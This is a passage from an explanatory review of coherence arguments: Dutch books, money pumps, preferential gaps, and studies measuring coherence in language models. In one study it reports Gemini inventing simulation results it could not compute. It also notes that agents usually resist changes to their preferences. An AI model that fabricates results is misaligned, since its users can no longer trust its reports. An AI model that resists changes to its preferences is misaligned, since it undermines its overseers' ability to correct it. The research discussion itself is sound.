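The converse is also true. If an agent's probabilities obey the rules, no finite set of bets at the agent's prices can lose it money in every possible case. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero, so the whole set does too, whereas a set that always lost money would have a negative average. The agent can still lose money if its probabilities are inaccurate. Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to rain in the desert every day, and 0.1 to no rain, obeys the rules but will lose a lot of money betting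 at those prices.

In a Dutch book, the agent places all the bets at once, so how it looks ahead doesn't matter. The Dutch book works only if the agent is willing to buy or sell at its stated prices and prices each ticket separately. An agent that added up the cost of both tickets before paying could refuse the deal, though its probabilities would still contradict each other.

### Dutch books over time

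Another kind of Dutch book works against agents that update their probabilities wrongly. Suppose the travel assistant gives rain tonight a probability of 0.5. It gives the morning train a 0.8 probability of being late if it rains and a 0.2 probability if it stays dry, so its overall probability of lateness is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Under conditioning, the standard rule for updating, the assistant should raise its probability of lateness to 0.8 if it rains. But this assistant will raise it only to 0.6. If the night is dry, it will correctly lower the probability to 0.2.

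Averaged over the weather, its probability tomorrow will be 0.4, although today it is 0.5. A bookmaker can exploit the difference with three trades, which Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, describe in general form, following the philosophers Paul Teller and David Lewis. The assistant first buys a ticket for 0.50 that pays 1.00 if the train is late. It also sells, for 0.40, a promise to pay whatever price it will put on such a ticket tomorrow. Once the weather is known, it sells the bookmaker a ticket on lateness at its new price. Its gains and losses are:

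| Trade | Rain, late | Rain, on time | Dry, late | Dry, on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ticket today | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sells promise | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Sells ticket tomorrow | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The assistant regards each trade as fair when it makes it, but it loses 0.10 in all four cases. As with the circular money pump, it could refuse the trades if it considered the whole series in advance.

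Reason and colleagues calculate the largest share of its wealth that an agent can lose in this way, if it must always be able to cover what it might owe:

Maximum sure loss = D / (1 + D)

Here D is the largest gap, across all events, between the agent's present probability and the average of its probabilities after the update. In the example D is 0.1, so the bookmaker can take 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, of the assistant's wealth. Since D cannot exceed 1, the agent loses at most half its wealth from one update.

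### Reasoners with limited computation

No real reasoner can fully follow the rules of probability, because they require assigning probability 1 to every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.1 to some very distant digit of pi being a 7. The digit is already fixed, so someone with enough computing power could work it out and bet with the agent at a guaranteed profit. Yet 0.1 seems sensible for an agent that can't do the calculation.

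Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction*. They imagine a reasoner that posts daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims while a separate process gradually proves theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. The reasoner only has to avoid exploitation by traders whose strategies a computer can calculate fairly quickly, not by traders with unlimited computing power. It may still lose some money to a trader with a quickly calculated strategy, as long as that trader's winnings don't grow without limit.

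The researchers proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders smoothly as prices change.

The reasoner's probabilities converge over time, and in the limit they obey the rules of probability. Before then, it can learn patterns in mathematical statements well before it can prove them. For example, if no fast trader can predict a series of distant digits of pi, the probability it gives to each digit being a 7 approaches 0.1. The algorithm is much too slow to use in practice, but it shows that a reasoner can break the rules every day and still avoid unlimited losses to the traders it is likely to meet.

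### Predicting words and assigning probabilities

Language models raise a different problem, because their training begins with predicting the next word. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this makes coherent answers impossible. A model asked for the probability of an event predicts which number is likely to come next in the text, which is a different task from judging how likely the event is.

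In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 as the answer to "is A true?", 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But if the software always picks the most probable word, the model will answer "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B". The answers can also contradict each other if the software picks words at random according to their probabilities.

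The same thing can happen with preferences. Suppose a model treats three rankings of the trips as equally likely: flight, train, coach; train, coach, flight; and coach, flight, train. Two of the three put the flight above the train, two put the train above the coach, and two put the coach above the flight. If the software picks the more likely answer to each question about two trips, the choices form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

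Goldstein concludes that language models are guaranteed to be vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps, and suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from dangerous models. The guarantee depends on two assumptions, which he states and examines. The first is that an ideal model's word probabilities reflect the meaning of the sentences, and the second is that the model is uncertain about claims concerning likelihoods and preferences. The second assumption can fail when a model has worked out that the likelihood of an event is 0.3, because it may then put nearly all its probability on the answer "0.3", and its answers to related questions could be coherent. Goldstein also says that his results mainly concern questions put to a model in separate conversations, and that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation.

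### Tests on language models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested both situations. They took forecasting questions from a public set called ForecastBench and asked three models for probabilities: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which can reason before answering, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not. There were 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

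- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- If one event includes another, it should get at least as high a probability. Each scenario had six thresholds, such as a share price falling below $150, $140 and so on.
- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Some of Gemini's answers were:

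| Rule | Question | Answer | Related question | Answer | Sure loss per 1.00 staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same event | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027? | 0.03 | Death toll reaches four figures? | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inclusion | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 0.60 | At least 75%? | 0.80 | at least 0.20 |
| Sum to 1 | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026? | 0.35 | China does not? | 0.88 | 0.23 |

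When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, the violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma. They also fell markedly for Qwen. If a model's earlier answer of 0.35 is in the conversation, the model only needs to subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the opposite outcome. The drop fits Goldstein's distinction between a model and a single conversation with it. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep a common set of beliefs across conversations.

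The rates for separate conversations may overstate the problem. The researchers counted any deviation as a violation, so a sum of 1.01 counts as much as a sum of 1.23. They also used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between attempts, so some violations may come from random variation rather than wording. A few of the pairs are also not exact. One uses "block" and "strike down" interchangeably for court rulings on postal ballot restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Another treats Elon Musk's removal as head of Tesla as the opposite of his staying in charge, although he could resign.

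Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update on evidence. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt contained all the numbers needed to calculate the exact probabilities. In another, it played Twenty Questions about animals. Five models did both tasks without reasoning first. By the end, a program that updated exactly and chose its own experiments gave the true answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points more probability than any of the models did.

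Reasoning made a large difference. In one protein example, Gemma gave the two remaining candidates probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct 0.967 and 0.033 with it. A harder version of the task had no formula for the answer. Gemini recognised that it needed a simulation, but without the tools to run one it made up the results, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave that protein 27%. So when a model has the relevant numbers, the coherence of its updates depends heavily on how much it can calculate before answering.

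### Measuring incoherence in other predictive models

The formula D / (1 + D) gives a natural scale for incoherence, but D is hard to estimate from a limited number of updates. Reason and colleagues therefore measure a related quantity, the incoherence ratio. They repeatedly have a model generate data from its own predictions, update on the data and predict again. If the model is coherent, its new predictions will, on average, equal its old ones. The ratio divides the squared size of any systematic shift by the variance between repetitions, so it is 0 for a coherent model and 1 when the squared shift equals the variance. It doesn't convert directly into a share of wealth, so the losses in the formula remain theoretical.

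They applied the ratio to statistical and machine-learning models that predict from tables of data, not to language models. Across eight datasets, methods that update by exact conditioning had ratios indistinguishable from zero. On the regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, the median ratio was 0.47 for a nearest-neighbours method and 0.90 for CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Accuracy didn't guarantee coherence. A neural network called TabPFN made the best predictions on seven of the eight datasets, but its ratio on the classification datasets was at least ten times that of a less accurate, nearly coherent method.

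In a further experiment, eight kinds of model had to choose which data to collect next. The researchers scored the choices with two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. For these models, the formulas picked different data in 26% to 80% of decisions. Models with higher incoherence ratios had more distorted scores, but the ratio did not predict how much a disagreement hurt performance, which depended on the model's accuracy. An incoherent model may therefore lose very little, and a coherent one can lose a great deal if it is badly wrong.

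None of these works shows a model losing money to a Dutch book or money pump outside a test. Filbry and colleagues calculated the losing bets from the models' answers without placing any. None of the researchers looked for real losses, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they don't occur. The models broke the rules most often across separate conversations, and companies commonly deploy models that way. If a company let a model quote binding prices to customers, someone could buy in one conversation and sell at a higher price in another.

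## Whether avoiding exploitation makes capable AI coherent

Omohundro predicted that capable AI systems would become coherent because incoherent ones are open to exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, identifies two premises behind this prediction: that a money pump or similar argument supports each axiom of expected utility theory, and that AI systems at least as capable as humans will not be exploitable. If both are true, such systems will satisfy all four axioms, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they will act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects both premises. He also doubts that the conclusion would be very informative, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

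### What the theorems prove

People who write about AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no such theorems. The ones people cite prove other things:

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms | Does not mention trades or losses |
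| Savage | The same kind of result for an agent that supplies its own probabilities | Does not mention trades or losses |
| Dutch book | An agent is open to a sure loss if its probabilities break the rules | Does not restrict preferences |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

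The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated strategies. But its proof describes each policy by a list of utilities, one for each set of circumstances, and an agent with preferential gaps has no single utility function that could assign them.

Money pumps connect preferences to losses, but they are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the case for completeness fails, the case for the other three axioms weakens too. However, an agent with a cycle of strict preferences still loses money if it judges each trade separately.

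Bales thinks continuity is the least well-supported axiom, and Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for it. Bales imagines an AI system that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. The system would pay to reduce even the smallest chance of that outcome. A swindler might demand £100 to prevent infinite suffering, but the system would have to assess whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere. It is therefore hard to see why competition would remove this trait. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how AI behaves, but he doesn't argue for this.

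### An agent that cannot compare two trips

A common defence of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes this defence but notes that Savage and the economists Aumann, Bewley and Mandler argued against treating completeness as a requirement of rationality. Someone who has to pick one of two options may pick arbitrarily, so their choice doesn't show that they prefer that option or are indifferent between the two.

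Suppose the travel assistant ranks trips by speed and low emissions but has no exact tradeoff between them. It gives speed a weight anywhere from 40% to 60%, and prefers one trip to another only if the first scores higher at every weight in that range.

| Trip | Speed | Low emissions | Total with speed at 40% | Total with speed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast flight (A) | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
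| Slower flight (A−) | 9 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Train (B) | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The assistant prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between the train and either flight. This is a preferential gap, because making the flight slightly faster doesn't break the tie. A dealer now makes two offers to the assistant, which holds a ticket for the fast flight:

```
Offer 1: swap the fast flight (A) for the train (B)?
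|
|-- Keep ---- fast flight (A)
|
\-- Swap ---- Offer 2: swap the train (B) for the slower flight (A−)?
                |-- Keep ---- train (B)
                \-- Swap ---- slower flight (A−)
```

If the assistant accepts both offers, it ends up with the slower flight when it could have kept the faster one, so accepting both is a dominated strategy. But its preferences only permit the two swaps, whereas the agent in the circular pump prefers every swap it makes. Philosophers call a pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences compel it to take the loss, and this one is not forcing.

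Thornley points out that the assistant can protect itself with a simple rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the fast flight for the train, the rule forbids the slower flight, so the assistant keeps the train. It has no preference between the train and the slower flight, so following the rule doesn't require it to act against its preferences.

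The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Any option worse than X is also worse than A, so the rule forbids that option too and cannot make the agent take it instead of X. The only remaining problem is when every option is worse than A, and an agent that looks ahead would not have turned down A to get there.

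Gustafsson objects to agents that stick to plans, arguing that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything now. That objection has some force when an agent keeps to a plan despite preferring something else, but less here, because the assistant uses the past only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open.

### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a rule of this kind works far beyond the two-offer case. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has the agent compare whole plans. The agent discards any plan that it ranks below another, and any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the rest, it may pick any plan that it did not rank below some alternative at an earlier stage. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle in them includes a strict preference.

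Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain when its preferences merely permit this. When there is no uncertainty, even an agent that judges each trade separately is unexploitable, and an agent that looks ahead and follows Petersen's rule is also opportunistic. This remains true under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its later choices doesn't need that condition, but it does need the check on earlier stages, because Petersen shows that backward reasoning without the check can still let an agent miss a gain.

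An agent might avoid losses in this way but gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose the assistant swaps the fast flight for the train, believing no more offers will come, and the dealer then unexpectedly offers the slower flight. The assistant must keep the train, as if it preferred the train to the slower flight. Petersen proves that surprises do not restrict the agent's choices in this way if they involve no new options. For surprises that do involve new options, he proves a limit on the effect. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, the agent can always still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

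The limit applies only if the options can be sorted like this, and the travel assistant's options can't be. A new train that scores 5 for speed and 10 for low emissions would total 8.0 with speed at 40% and 7.0 with speed at 60%. The assistant would prefer it to both the fast flight and the old train, but it still couldn't compare those two with each other. So the proof that the assistant can avoid losses covers more cases than the proof that the gaps in its preferences will last.

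### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Thornley by assembling a coherence theorem from existing results. The complete class theorem requires transitive and complete preferences. He would justify transitivity by charging an agent a penny for each trade around a cycle in its preferences. He would justify completeness by swapping any two goods that the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps to finish a money pump. He suggested that an agent with no preference either way would have no reason to object.

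The second part fails for an agent that follows Thornley's rule, because such an agent refuses some swaps between options it can't compare. The first part doesn't establish transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A and C. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. A dealer could let the agent choose between A and C and, if it chose C, charge it a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. But an agent that can foresee these trades takes A at the start, because choosing C would leave it with A minus two pence.

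Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. He asked for a concrete case of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated. The travel assistant can be such a case. When offered all three trips, it sometimes books the fast flight and sometimes the train, but never the slower flight. When offered only the train and the slower flight, it sometimes books one and sometimes the other. If it were maximising a fixed utility function and varying its choice only between ties, the train would have the same utility as each flight, so the two flights would have the same utility too. Yet it always picks the fast flight over the slower one, and it never ends up with a trip worse than one it could have had.

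This shows that such an agent is possible. Yudkowsky also doubts that anything good at steering the future would work this way, and an example with three trips can't settle whether he is right.

### Two people and a pizza

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once held a view close to Thornley's. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades. He suggested treating such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade.

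He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee like this has a reason to make its preferences complete. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and they accept a swap only if both of them prefer the new topping:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
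| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni to it. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often, and anchovy as often as before.

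For example, suppose that without a contract John and David would get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 30%. A contract that shifts 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni raises John's expected utility from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, because the agent gains by committing itself to more complete preferences.

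Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the gain depends on the veto. Suppose the travel assistant holds the slower flight, and can trade it for the train and then the train for the fast flight. A committee with vetoes refuses the first trade and misses the fast flight. Thornley proposes a different rule, Caprice, under which an agent never follows a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by all its utility functions and better by at least one. An agent that follows Caprice makes the first trade, so it gains nothing from a contract.

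Wentworth objected that an agent seldom knows which trades will come along. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the dealer will offer the fast flight in exchange for the train. Another commenter argued that keeping the slower flight would then be a mistake. Swapping leads either to the fast flight, which is better, or to the train, which is not worse. Thornley answered that "not worse" is different from "at least as good", and that anyone who treats them alike ends up with circular preferences. To see why, suppose each trip also comes in a slightly better version (+) and a slightly worse one (−), and consider gambles on a coin toss:

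1. The train beats a gamble on train− if heads and flight+ if tails, because it is better on heads and not worse on tails.
2. That gamble beats the flight, because it is not worse on heads and better on tails.
3. The flight beats a gamble on flight− if heads and train+ if tails.
4. That gamble beats the train, which completes the circle.

Thornley's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, and his position survives even a more demanding test. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that agents with gaps must prefer one gamble to another if it gives them the same chances of outcomes they prefer. This test doesn't require the assistant to swap the slower flight for the train, because at least half the time the swap leads to the train, which the assistant doesn't prefer to the slower flight.

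If the agent doesn't look ahead at all, it never finds out that it missed a better trip, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer or a training process could still make the change for it. Whether completing the agent's preferences would help then depends on which offers are likely. Thornley considers an agent that must choose between A and B. In half of cases, choosing A means missing a later offer of something better than A, and in the other half, choosing B means missing something better than B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated choice is:

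0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

No value of p reduces this, so committing the agent to A or to B gains nothing. But if the first case has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B lowers the chance of a dominated choice to 0.4. Wentworth expects such imbalances to be common in a large world with many kinds of trade.

Thornley concedes that an agent may be indifferent to losing its gaps. An agent usually resists changes to its preferences, because its present preferences would then go unsatisfied. But if an agent has a gap between A and B and someone gives it a preference for A, it will only do things it was already willing to do. He calls this possibility "a serious limitation" for anyone who wants the gaps to last, and suggests training the agent to value keeping its preferences as they are.

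The case for a contract is strongest for groups whose members have real vetoes, such as business partners. A single program can get the same benefit by planning ahead, though it may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences.

### Whether the agent's preferences are still incomplete

Wentworth also questioned whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule has incomplete preferences in any sense that matters. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argued that it picks one plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If so, the rule makes trammelling happen all at once instead of preventing it.

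Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Given the same choice again, it might walk to the water.

If a preference is a disposition to choose, Petersen is right, because an agent can be disposed to make choices it didn't make on a particular occasion. A tester can easily check this in software by restarting the assistant from the same state many times. If the assistant sometimes books the train and sometimes the slower flight, and its choices still vary when a faster flight replaces the slower one, it has a preferential gap, since a complete ranking would not produce this pattern.

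Wentworth's objection is more serious for an assistant that runs for years without a restart. Every option it turns down adds to the options it must later refuse, so it has fewer and fewer free choices. Thornley accepts that its preferences might eventually become complete in practice, though he thinks this could take a very long time or never happen. Anyone relying on a particular gap in its preferences would therefore need to check that the gap was still there.

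An agent with complete preferences may also be easier to build. It needs only a score for each option, while an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a way to remember what it has refused. This simplicity might make training more likely to produce complete preferences, whether or not they help the agent avoid exploitation.

### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace defends a more modest claim in her essay for AI Impacts, that exploitation pushes AI systems towards coherence but doesn't guarantee that they become coherent. She describes three ways this pressure could work: an agent may have a reason to reform itself, its makers may have a reason to reform it, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

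One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant has separate internal preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to change, even though someone could describe it as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

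Grace expects such changes to make agents pursue their goals more effectively. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and stop wasting balls on trades that cancel out. It is much less likely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of purchases. She offers this as a plausible guess, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure have not made humans coherent.

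She has also raised a problem for the idea that incoherent agents have a reason to become more coherent. Suppose an agent considers an apple exactly as good as $1, and also exactly as good as $2. A dealer can buy its apple for $1, sell it back for $2 and keep the difference. The agent now has $1 less, but it values $1 and $2 each the same as an apple, so it is hard to say that it has lost anything by its own standards. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, the loaf is also worth both one apple and two apples. These inconsistencies can spread until the agent has as much reason to become less coherent as to become more so. Grace observed that people don't seem to behave like this, and that they tend to become more coherent over time, but she did not have an argument that would apply to an unfamiliar kind of mind.

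The problem is less serious when the pressure to change comes from outside the system. The people who pay for the assistant prefer $2 to $1, whatever the assistant's valuations imply. In Grace's example, someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be perfectly coherent, since it may simply care about the day of the week, but its owner still has a reason to change it. Owners therefore push a system towards serving their preferences, and make it more coherent only where incoherence gets in the way of that.

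In his 2019 essay *Coherent Behaviour in the Real World is an Incoherent Concept*, Richard Ngo doubts that coherence is well defined for real agents. One difficulty is that a real agent never faces exactly the same choice twice. An assistant that books a flight on Monday and a train on Tuesday may have contradicted itself, or it may care about something that changed overnight. Grace responds by looking at what produces the behaviour. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. This answer works only for systems that contain something like preferences, and Grace accepts that the argument may not apply to others.

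### What coherence costs

Even if a system would gain from becoming coherent, the gain may be too small to justify the effort. Bales points to company boards, which face intense competition but often decide by majority vote. Majority votes can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is transitive, just as a language model's answers can when the model treats three rankings of the trips as equally likely. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles much or because voting has other advantages.

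An agent loses nothing from being exploitable if nobody exploits it. To run a money pump, a dealer must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the goods. A dealer who can do all this can probably also lie, make threats or trade on better information, and coherent preferences give no protection against these. Designers might protect the system better by teaching it to recognise fraud or understand financial markets than by making its preferences coherent.

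Coherence also takes a great deal of computation. A system that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts about the world has more than a billion combinations to consider, and each additional fact doubles that number. Bales cites work by van Rooij and colleagues and by Bossaerts and colleagues, who argue that acting "as if" one maximised expected utility is no easier than calculating it. A system that always made the right choices would have solved the same intractable problem in another way. He doesn't think this rules out coherence altogether, because a system can use a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation. But a coarser description omits some facts, and an approximation leaves some incoherence.

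If an AI system with circular preferences designs a successor, making the successor coherent has another drawback. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that capable systems will probably become more coherent than they would otherwise have been, mainly in situations that they encounter often and where exploitation is a real danger. Companies deploy language models that contradict themselves across separate conversations, which is consistent with this conclusion.

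### Which claims survive

The first step of Omohundro's argument holds for only some kinds of incoherence. An agent with circular preferences that takes each trade as it comes will lose money to anyone who offers the right trades. But an agent with preferential gaps, however capable it is, can avoid losing anything if it plans ahead and remembers what it has turned down. An agent with gaps doesn't maximise expected utility, so avoiding exploitation doesn't require doing so, and the third step of the argument does not follow.

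The second step holds as a claim about tendencies. Designers, training and competition should remove incoherence that is common, causes substantial losses and is easy to fix. How much incoherence fits that description depends on the system and its surroundings, so a given AI system's coherence has to be measured.

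## How coherent language models' choices are

Researchers measure how coherent a language model's preferences are by asking it to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether one utility function fits its answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 and concluded that the preferences of large models are highly coherent. Several papers from 2026 found frequent contradictions in models at least as capable as the ones they tested.

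### From choices to a utility function

Most of the later studies adapt the method of Mazeika and colleagues, which has six steps:

1. Describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and tell the model to answer only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, because the model can't answer "neither".
2. Ask again with the outcomes in the opposite order, to cancel out any tendency to pick whichever comes first.
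3. Repeat the question 20 times, ten in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Find the utilities that best fit these records.
5. Use the utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting.
6. Pick sets of three outcomes at random and estimate how often the model's choices among them form a cycle.

Suppose the travel assistant picks the flight over the train all ten times when the flight comes first, and six times out of ten when it comes second. Its pooled preference for the flight is 80%. The fitted model treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and assumes that the assistant picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability that it picks X over Y is then:

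P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ(X)² + σ(Y)²) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the flight has a mean of 1 and the train a mean of 0.4, both with a spread of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.85), or about 80%. A program adjusts the means and spreads until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The method treats the assistant's inconsistency as random variation around a stable ranking.

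The fifth step tests whether an agent's choices follow such a ranking. If they do, knowing that it prefers A to B and B to C helps predict its choice between A and C. If they don't, the predictions should be right only about half the time. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, but by default the method uses only about 9,000, chosen to be informative.

### Larger models and fewer cycles

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a ceramic mug to physicists discovering a new particle. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with general capability; its correlation with scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, was 0.76. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models. GPT-4o's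 rate seems slightly higher, since the paper gives its logarithm as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10.

These results are strong evidence that the choices aren't random, but a model could produce them without a detailed ranking. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into three equal groups (good, neutral and bad) and chooses at random between outcomes in the same group. Two thirds of pairs combine different groups, and a fitted utility function would predict all of those and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 83%. A cycle could occur only if all three outcomes came from the same group, which happens one time in nine, and a quarter of those sets would form a cycle. The cycle rate would therefore be 2.8%, close to GPT-4o's. An accuracy of 92% would take about six groups, so GPT-4o makes finer distinctions than the three-group model, but its choices within each group could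 still be inconsistent.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively models chose between two outcomes. GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. The random program averaged 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. But a model forced to choose between two outcomes must pick one even if it has a preferential gap.

They also tested how models value lotteries, which comes closer to testing the full von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were an ordinary outcome, then compared it with the lottery's expected utility. The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87. It also fell with capability when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to judge them itself, as with an upcoming election. But a model with a small average error could still make the Allais choices,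 because those depend on how it handles a few carefully chosen lotteries.

The larger models' internal activity also contained information about the utilities. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. The formula did little better than chance on the smallest of three Llama models, but on the largest, with 70 billion parameters, it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This does not show that the model uses the information to choose.

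### Seven versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested finer distinctions. They took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single feature. They call each outcome and its six variants a ladder. A ladder for the travel assistant might be a train trip with seven different delays, from three hours to none. If the assistant compares each version with the same flight, a shorter delay should never make it less likely to pick the train.

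After human reviewers and a second model checked the ladders, 100 remained. The researchers compared every version in each ladder with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model picked each of the seven versions over one fixed alternative. A curve passes their main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one version to the next.

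Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training, and the highest was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but that preference didn't always carry over when they compared the versions with something else. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

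A completely flat curve passes the test, although it shows no response to the improvements. Flatness can be reasonable, since no improvement in a train's punctuality should make it preferable to ending a war, but such a curve is very little evidence of whether the model values punctuality coherently. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of Opus 4.6's curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model in the study. The share was 87.4% for the early version of GLM-4.5, which passed the main test least often. Some of Opus's lead may therefore come from how little it responded to the ladders. Opus also wrote the ladders, which could have helped it.

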